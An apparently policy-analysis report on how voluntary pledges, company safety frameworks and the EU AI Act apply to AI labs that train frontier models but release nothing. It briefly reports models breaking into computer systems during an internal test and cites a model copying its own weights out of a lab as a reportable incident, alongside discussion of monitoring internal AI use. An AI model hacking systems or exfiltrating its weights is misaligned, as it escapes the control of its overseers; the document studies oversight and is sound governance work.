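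*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many of the written commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. METR's count of eight may also be too high by now. In July 2026 a panel of reviewers said that four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

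The Seoul commitments contain no penalties, so none of this led to one. Companies that broke their promise risked only criticism, which is less of a threat to a lab with no customers.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Zuckerberg proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads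 of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD came to the White House meeting but didn't sign, and that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, didn't sign either.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep the models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways;
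- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law one day. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open.

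*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a change of direction. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, and in September he endorsed what he called "self-policing". The accord gives the government a smaller role, but it covers more at a lab that releases nothing, because the accord's internal controls have to work during training, whereas a review before release would never take place.

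### Deadlines for the six signatories

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, to coordinate federal AI policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

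Task force members and the signatories met on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each board committee is to meet to review compliance.

It isn't clear how firm these dates are. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January.

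### What the accord would change at the test lab

If the test lab signed, it would have to do three things it can currently avoid: monitor its models during training, hire an outsider to check the monitoring, and make a board committee responsible for following up. Having no product would not exempt it from any of these, and the 2023 commitments contain no similar requirements.

The accord's controls may not cover internal use. They apply during training and deployment, and the test lab has finished its training run and deployed nothing to outsiders. If deployment means external release, the lab could argue that its models are now in neither phase, although its staff use them every day. The argument is weak, because companies must also keep their models from breaking into other systems. OpenAI's models did that during an internal test in July, two months before the accord, and the drafters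 can hardly have meant to exclude such cases. Still, adding "internal use" to the text would have settled the matter.

The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the test lab's only control were a weekly review of its models' activity logs, an auditor could confirm that the review took place every week without asking whether a week was too long to wait. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fix this over time.

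The board committee could also be hard to set up. A young private company's board often consists of its founders and a few investors. The investors are independent of management, but they also want the lab to reach superintelligence before its rivals, so they may not be the best people to decide whether a problem is serious enough to delay a training run.

The accord would require less of the test lab than the Seoul commitments do in two respects. None of its four layers sets a threshold at which the company must stop; the company only has to fix the problems it finds. And the auditor reports to the board committee, so a signatory could comply in full while the public and the government learned nothing about its models. The Seoul commitments require a signatory to publish its thresholds and promise to stop at them, but they don't require an outsider to check whether it does.

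No other company appears to have signed the accord since September. The White House named only the original six at the December meeting, with SpaceX in place of xAI. LaCasse reports that Microsoft did join a separate British pledge that month, the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Its signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

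SSI's closest link to the accord is its investor Nvidia. The signatories accepted responsibility only for developing their own technology safely, so the accord does not require Nvidia to ask SSI for an auditor or a board committee. Nvidia has seen SSI's research, however, and is in a better position to ask than any government.

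## Developers' own safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written theirs. All three work roughly the same way. The company names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. A framework covers only the company that adopts it, so none of these applies to the test lab or to SSI. But a young lab that wanted a framework would probably start by copying one of the three, and its obligations would then depend a great deal on which one.

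### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Under section 3.1, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly available models. It also covers a model that only staff use if Anthropic decides the model could pose risks from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and that these risks "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses in-house for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

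Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses far greater risks of these kinds than any it has publicly analysed. Without this rule, a model could stay out of the reports for about seven months, longer than GPT-4 spent inside OpenAI before its release. Each report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that staff start using just after that date first appears in the next report, which is published up to six months after the previous one.

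Training alone triggers far fewer requirements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approves "relevant" development decisions (section 4), but Anthropic doesn't have to publish anything before starting a training run.

The most important threshold for a lab without products is automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second case requires at least double the normal rate, or two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

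In July, Anthropic clarified that it does not count the threshold as met if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but overall progress is steady or slowing. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could therefore stay below the threshold even if its models did most of the research, because the shortage of computing power might keep total progress steady.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and run an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to report on this work, with at least one outside reviewer. A lab with no customers could take all of these measures.

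### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in May 2025, allowed interim measures when the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Still, the company had promised to meet its own standard whatever its competitors did.

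Version 3.0 removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. It now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

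Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy retains two conditional promises to delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can.

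A lab that has signed nothing can weaken the second promise by staying secretive. If SSI seemed close to a highly capable model and published nothing about its safeguards, Anthropic would struggle to find strong evidence about *all* its competitors. The condition would then not be met, and Anthropic's own policy would not require it to delay.

Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still pause voluntarily. It used this freedom in November, when it postponed its next pretraining run to January.

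### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels for each. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could create a kind of threat with no real precedent.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. If a model at the test lab were good enough at biology to reach High, the lab would have to strengthen security for its weights, but it could put off the safeguards against misuse indefinitely because it has no customers who could misuse the model.

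OpenAI's framework covers some internal use below Critical. OpenAI tests major agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what its systems can do, even if only its staff will use them. The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models at High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI announced the current version of its framework in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, promising stronger requirements for reducing risks sufficiently. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use, which the first version had barely mentioned. But it found the safeguards too loosely specified to be much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that they worked.

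OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards it would require at the Critical level, and said that it would halt development at that level until it had. It expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. It also announced that month that it would revise the framework. In September it classified Astra as Critical. It does not appear to have published a revised framework by December, so version 2 still seems to be in force.

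OpenAI has a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. But OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, so the newer document does not replace the missing revision.

### Google DeepMind and large-scale internal use

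Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. When a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, the company writes a safety case before releasing the model to the public. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptably low. An internal governance body decides whether the argument is good enough.

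The third version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models that reach the thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind reasoned that such a model might act without direction, and that staff would probably build it into the process of developing other models. Both could happen at a lab without a product. A model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not need the same review before internal use.

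Google DeepMind doesn't appear to specify how many users, agents or chips make internal use "large-scale". A lab could call its use small because it has only 50 employees, even if they ran thousands of copies of a model around the clock. Google DeepMind has revised the framework before, so these details may have changed.

The table compares the main duties in the three frameworks by trigger.

| Framework | During training | During internal use | At external release |
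|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Delay in two scenarios involving competitors (Appendix A) | Coverage of the riskiest internal models in Risk Reports, and a 30-day analysis between reports (section 3.1) | Coverage of every public model in Risk Reports, and an analysis of any that is significantly more capable (section 3.1) |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards at Critical; security for weights from High | Tests of major agents; safeguards against misalignment at High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse at High; published test results |
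| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Regular capability tests; security for weights at certain thresholds | A safety case for large-scale use at the AI-research thresholds | A safety case for a model that has reached a threshold |

### Why system cards wait for a release

A system card describes one model, and the model's release sets a deadline for writing it. By then the company has settled on a version to sell, its testers have finished their main tests, and customers and journalists want to know what the model can do. A company that releases nothing has no such deadline and no new readers waiting for a card.

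A periodic report has to cover the whole company on a given date, including which models staff are using, what permissions those models have, and which safeguards have changed since the last report. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause like this removes the usual occasion for a system card, but it does not postpone the next Risk Report.

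Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August suggests that much of the risk may come from AI use inside the company. It has sections on unreleased models and on the review that precedes internal use. One of its central claims is that catastrophic harm from external use, caused by certain kinds of misalignment, is "unlikely compared with internal usage". If Anthropic is right, a system that informs the public only when models are released will often do so after the larger risk has already arisen.

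The two kinds of document can also differ in their conclusions without contradicting each other. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its automated-research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true. A company can reasonably expect to cross a threshold soon even when none of its existing models crosses it.

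But a periodic report can leave a lot out. Anthropic decides which internal models are risky enough to include, and it can redact trade secrets, though it must disclose that each redaction exists. Outside review is compulsory in two cases (section 3.6). Anthropic must get one if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, requests it, though that review may be private. It must also get one if a report covers highly capable models and its redactions keep a reader from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. Anthropic's November finding rested on expectations about future models, so it isn't obvious that any model counts as highly capable yet.

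### A year at the test lab

Suppose the test lab finishes its training run, then copies each framework in turn, changing only the company's name, and releases nothing for a year.

| Framework copied | Owed to the public | Owed inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two to four Risk Reports, any 30-day analysis, and a safety roadmap with public updates | Quarterly reports to the board on suspected breaches, and roughly one outside review of procedures |
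| OpenAI | Nothing on a fixed date | Tests of major internal agents, and safeguards if a model reaches a threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing on a fixed date | Regular tests, and a safety case for large-scale use if a model reaches an AI-research threshold |

Anthropic's framework is the only one of the three under which the public would reliably learn anything. Even under that framework, the lab might publish very little. It has no public models to cover. Its models write code and run experiments under its researchers' direction, so it could say they are not doing "fully autonomous research". If it also judged that they posed no serious risk from misalignment or automated research, it could publish two Risk Reports in a year with no model in scope. Readers would at least see that claim, and could ask how the lab had reached it after training a model with 2×10^26 operations.

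Some of Anthropic's duties would not fit a small company. Anthropic must share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, but SSI had just over 50 in August. Anthropic also briefs and consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The test lab would have to create a similar body or drop those clauses.

If the lab's models tripled its rate of progress halfway through the year, and the pace was still increasing, the lab would cross the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's policy, which requires only a doubling. It would then have to build its "eyes on everything" system and bring in an outside reviewer. It would have to delay development only if it also met one of the two conditions about competitors, so a lab that thought its rivals were close behind could continue.

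Under OpenAI's framework, tripling the pace of progress would probably not reach the Critical level, which requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. The lab would have to improve security for its weights but would not have to halt development. If progress did become five times as fast, OpenAI's rule would be by far the strictest of the three, because the lab would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

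Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress compared with historical rates. A tripling of the pace ought to meet it. The lab would then need a safety case for large-scale internal use, and its own managers would decide whether the case was good enough. Under the framework, the company also aims to inform government authorities if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced. If the lab's managers accepted the safety case, they would have no reason to inform the authorities.

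A lab could adopt any of the three frameworks, use its own models to triple the speed of its research, and still have no clear duty to stop.

### Magic's policy for a company with little to sell

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, published its *AGI Readiness Policy* in 2024, when it was about two years old and had little on the market. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Magic considered its models too weak to need a full framework yet, so it committed to writing one later and specified when it would have to.

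Magic's main threshold was a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability. If a model exceeded it at the end of a training run, the company would have to add dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or a public release. High scores on Magic's private tests would have the same effect. If the dangerous-capability tests weren't ready by then, Magic would halt development until they were.

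This is a sensible design for a lab without products because the duty starts after training, whether or not a release is planned. Anyone can look up what LiveCodeBench contains and how other companies' models perform on it. The design also places few demands on a company whose models are still weak. Its main flaw is that only Magic can run the test on an unreleased Magic model, and its policy provides for reporting the scores to its board in reports that the public never sees.

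METR still counted this policy as Magic's published framework in December 2025, and Magic does not appear to have published the fuller one. Leading models from other companies had passed 50% on LiveCodeBench by early 2025. Under its policy, Magic must run the tests and adopt the safeguards it promised only once its own models pass that score. Outsiders can't tell whether they have, so after more than two years they don't know whether Magic has kept its promise.

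### Whether a company can bind itself

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so everything depends on trust. His objection applies to all these frameworks, because each company judges its own compliance, as the Seoul signatories do.

Anthropic's record partly supports the objection. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 became its first third-level model in May 2025, the policy no longer contained that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised its system of levels in October 2024, and that the current policy defined capability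 thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete countered that the current policy still lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised.

Anthropic has judged the seriousness of its own smaller lapses. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported several shortfalls, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days after a three-month deadline and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that all of them posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months. The extension may well have been the right decision, since Anthropic said the short interval led to rushed testing, but the company was relaxing a rule it had itself missed.

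The policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Two of those five redefined the automated-research threshold, and by November Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

The developers' best reply is that rigid promises would be worse. Nobody knows yet which tests will best detect dangerous capabilities in future models, so a company that fixed its tests in 2023 might now be running useless ones. A company that promises to stop even if its competitors continue may also break that promise when the time comes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concluded on balance that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. It also warned that others could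 use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that Anthropic's new reports rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate framework for legal compliance with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei answered Calvin's wider list of complaints with examples of what Anthropic had done at its own expense, including on California's SB 53 and in delaying the Mythos model. These examples are evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but weaker evidence that its framework binds it, because a company can make such choices without a framework.

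Outside review is a stronger answer. According to Zinner, METR read the unredacted section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report and openly criticised the public version. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR thought the public report understated it and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic still made the decision, but it couldn't control what METR published about its reasoning.

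A lab without products could invite the same kind of reviewer, but other checks would be harder to copy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met one of its roadmap goals in October 2026 by comparing its automated search for ways around its safeguards with the results of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. The test lab has no outside users, so it would have to recruit people to make that comparison. It also couldn't offer a worried employee much anonymity, because in a staff of 50 an unsigned complaint about a training run might have only three or four plausible authors.

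Anthropic disclosed its November determination in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, which can expose a company to legal liability if it misleads investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A privately funded lab with no plans to list its shares would not file such a prospectus. If that lab had copied Anthropic's framework, outsiders would probably have to wait for its next Risk Report to learn that it had crossed the threshold, and they might never learn this if it had copied OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's.

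## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's duties for AI models depend on a connection with the European market, and a lab that uses its models only internally may never have one. Because the Act is a law, a lab can't avoid it by declining to sign a pledge or by writing a lenient policy. Its duties for models also have no revenue test, and in that respect it suits a lab without products better than California's SB 53 does.

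### How a model comes under the Act

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. An AI system is what people use, usually a model combined with an interface, tools and permissions. The Act covers companies that place either on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers companies that put a *system* into service in the EU.

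"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, by supplying it, paid or free, for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to someone else or for the company's "own use in the Union". Only the second definition explicitly includes a company's own use, and it covers systems, not models. Most of the disagreement about in-house models comes from this difference.

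The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and hardware. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The European Commission enforces the rules for models, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the computation used to develop one. Developers add up the computation used for pretraining, later training and generating private synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a lab used 8×10^24 operations for pretraining, 1×10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2×10^24 for generating data, its total would be 1.1×10^25, above the threshold even though no single step was. Computation for experiments that only taught the researchers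 something doesn't count.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because labs allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, which could matter for a lab that builds models that use less compute.

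Only a "provider" has to give the notice, even though training appears to trigger the duty. The Act defines a provider of a model as a company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty as covering models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". A lab that doesn't plan to place its model on that market could train it with twenty times the threshold compute and conclude that it didn't have to give notice.

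### Whether in-house use counts

Kwon and Casper nevertheless find a way for the Act to cover a model that never leaves its developer. They rely on a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). The argument has three steps:

1. To use a model for research, a lab connects it to code, tools and computing power, which makes it part of a system.
2. When staff in the EU start using that system, the lab has put it into service for its own use.
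3. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. If the argument works, all the duties for models apply, including those for systemic risk.

Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab without products could fit this description, but the European Commission does not extend the exception to models with systemic risk in its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A model trained with 2×10^26 operations, like the test lab's, is presumably too large to qualify.

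The narrower reading leaves out any model that its developer never offers in the EU. Pistillo presents it as an objection and rejects it, but it has support in the Act's wording. Article 2(1)(a), which sets out which providers the Act covers, includes those that put systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Legislators could easily have added putting into service, since they used that term for models in the research exemptions later in the same article. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model that a lab never places on the market could therefore remain excluded indefinitely.

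Pistillo replies that "commercial activity" can include using something in one's own business, as it does in some other EU laws. He concedes that this stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would remove most of the difference between the Act's two terms. He also cites the Commission's guidelines, which list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But the full example covers only processes that a company needs to supply others with a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The test lab provides no product or service, so the example does little to support his argument for labs of this kind.

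Recital 97 is better support for the broad reading, but EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, not to override them. Pistillo himself uses this principle when another recital appears to widen an exemption for research. A lab could use the same principle to argue that the articles define placing on the market as supply to a market, and that a recital can't turn private use into supply. He could answer that Recital 97 only clarifies what the articles mean.

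He also points out that, under the narrow reading, the Act would have the odd effect of covering an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model while exempting one built on a company's most powerful general-purpose model.

The broad reading seems more likely to prevail for models above 10^25 operations. The European Commission repeats the third step of the argument in its guidelines, and it has excluded the largest models from the exception for internal processes. Neither document binds the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final. Even the broad reading applies only if somebody uses the system in the EU, so the dispute makes no difference to a lab that operates entirely outside the EU.

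A broad definition of deployment would not change this, because the Act's duties for models depend on market entry. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and EU and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release. Even so, a lab that deployed a model only in-house could dispute whether the Act's duties apply.

### The two research exemptions

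Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exemption covers experiments and may cover a training run that never leads to use in the EU. Kwon and Casper think it offers less protection once staff rely on the system for their work, because the system is then in service. The line between development and service will be hard to draw at a lab where researchers use a half-trained model to write code for the rest of its training. Pistillo leaves open exactly which pre-deployment activities the exemption covers.

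Article 2(6) can exempt a system from the Act even after it goes into service, but only if the developer built it and uses it "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A straight-shot lab has a better claim to this exemption than OpenAI because it can say that it only does research. Under Recital 25, a system that doesn't meet the sole-purpose test remains subject to the Act even if people use it for research, and research aimed at products loses its exemption once the resulting system goes into service.

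The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Developing a product or scaling up its production falls into a separate category. By analogy, he would exempt small models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault, but not systems that improve AI capabilities or the process of training new models.

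On this view, the test lab's models would fall outside the exemption because they write code and run experiments for their successors. The lab could answer that its research can't be oriented towards a product because it has none. It could also point out, as Pistillo does, that some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and that EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. A court need not follow a chemicals law when it interprets the AI Act.

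SSI would have more trouble defending this answer, because its founding statement calls superintelligence its one product. A regulator could quote that statement to show that the company's research is aimed at a product.

Some researchers have the opposite complaint, that the exemptions protect too little. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exemptions for scientific research don't fit the way AI researchers now work, and proposes amendments to give researchers more certainty. A wider exemption would help academics, but a company training the world's largest model could claim it too, unless legislators limited the size of the models it covers.

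The Commission has already used size to separate the two groups. It raised its guideline for recognising a general-purpose model to 10^23 training operations after finding that several of its smaller examples were research models from non-commercial groups. The test lab's training run uses 2,000 times that many operations.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act's duties for models. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Kwon and Casper note that the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, so signing it would not by itself bring the test lab's model under the Act.

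For models in scope, much of the chapter applies long before a release.

| Part of the chapter | When it applies | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1) | Not tied to a model's market entry | A high-level description of how it assesses and reduces risks, for regulators |
| Risk assessment (Measure 1.2) | Throughout a model's life, including development | Evaluations, including when training compute, computing power in use, or the model's tools and permissions change enough |
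| Decision to proceed (Measure 4.2) | Development, market release and use | Going ahead only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable |
| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Placing the model on the market, with updates after material changes | Detailed evaluation results and a description of the model, for regulators |
| Serious incident reports (Commitment 9) | Throughout a model's life | Reports to regulators, even on a model that is never released |

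Measure 4.2 resembles the Seoul promise to stop developing a model if its risks are intolerable. It has the same weakness, because Measure 4.1 lets developers define their own risk levels and decide what is acceptable. A lab might reason that a model used by fifty trusted employees is less dangerous than one used by a million strangers, and so apply weaker safeguards in-house.

Regulators would learn much more from the Model Report than from the framework. The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with other AI systems. A lab automating its own research would therefore have to describe nearly its whole business.

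Kwon and Casper think regulators would mostly have to do without a Model Report on an internal model, because the duty to write one depends on placing the model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their broad reading of the Act. If using a model in-house counts as placing it on the market, that use should also make the Model Report due. If it doesn't count, the model is outside the Act and the Code doesn't apply to it. A regulator that accepted their reading could therefore reasonably ask for the report as well as the framework.

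OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined, the trade publication PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. SSI does not appear to have signed. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The European Commission expects them to explain how they comply, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A lab therefore has almost no reason to sign unless the Act applies to it.

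### The test lab with and without a European connection

The answer for the test lab changes with its connection to the EU, although the model stays the same.

| Assumption | Is the model covered? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No staff, users or other presence in the EU | No | No duties under the Act |
| A research office in the EU whose staff use the model | Probably, on the broad reading | Notification and the duties for systemic risk |
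| A first paying customer in the EU | Yes | The same duties, with little room for dispute |

A lab with no products and no EU presence has not placed its model on the EU market or put a system into service there, so it has no obligations to the Commission, however capable the model is. SSI seems closest to this case, since its known offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

If the lab opened an office in Paris, and ten researchers there used the same coding agent as their colleagues in California, then on the broad reading the lab would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure its weights. It would also have to report serious incidents, which in the Commission's view include a model copying its own weights out of the lab. The public would receive only a summary of the training data.

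The lab could probably avoid all this by blocking the Paris office's access to the model. It might still send the researchers there results that the model produced in California. Pistillo notes that the Act covers companies abroad when people in the EU use their systems' output. But that rule concerns systems, and sharing output doesn't obviously put a system into service in the EU, so the duties for models might not apply under Recital 97. It is also unclear how much use in the EU would count as putting a system into service. A Californian researcher who worked from Lisbon for a month might put the agent into service there without anybody noticing.

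Having a paying customer would remove most of the doubt about whether the Act applies to a lab, and so would offering a free trial, because the Act covers supply "free of charge". A private preview for a European investor might count too. If a lab decided to sell its model a year after training it, it would presumably have two weeks from that decision to notify the Commission, since it was not a provider before then.

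The first sale can also bring models the lab keeps in-house under the Act. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, from the start of that run. If the lab sold a cautious version in Europe and kept a stronger version from the same run in-house, the Act's duties would cover both. A new pretraining run would produce a new model, and whether the Act covers in-house use of that model would again be open to dispute.

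The lab might instead try to sell a small model trained on the large one's outputs, a technique called distillation. The lab wouldn't have to count the computation that trained the large model, so the small one could stay below 10^25 operations. But it is uncertain whether the large model would still escape the Act, because the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

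### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A lab with no revenue can still be fined. The percentage exceeds €15 million only when turnover passes €500 million, so the test lab could be fined the full €15 million, roughly 6% of the estimated $280 million cost of its training run. That might persuade a small lab to comply, but SSI has raised billions of dollars and could treat it as a minor expense. The power to require safeguards would probably matter more to SSI.

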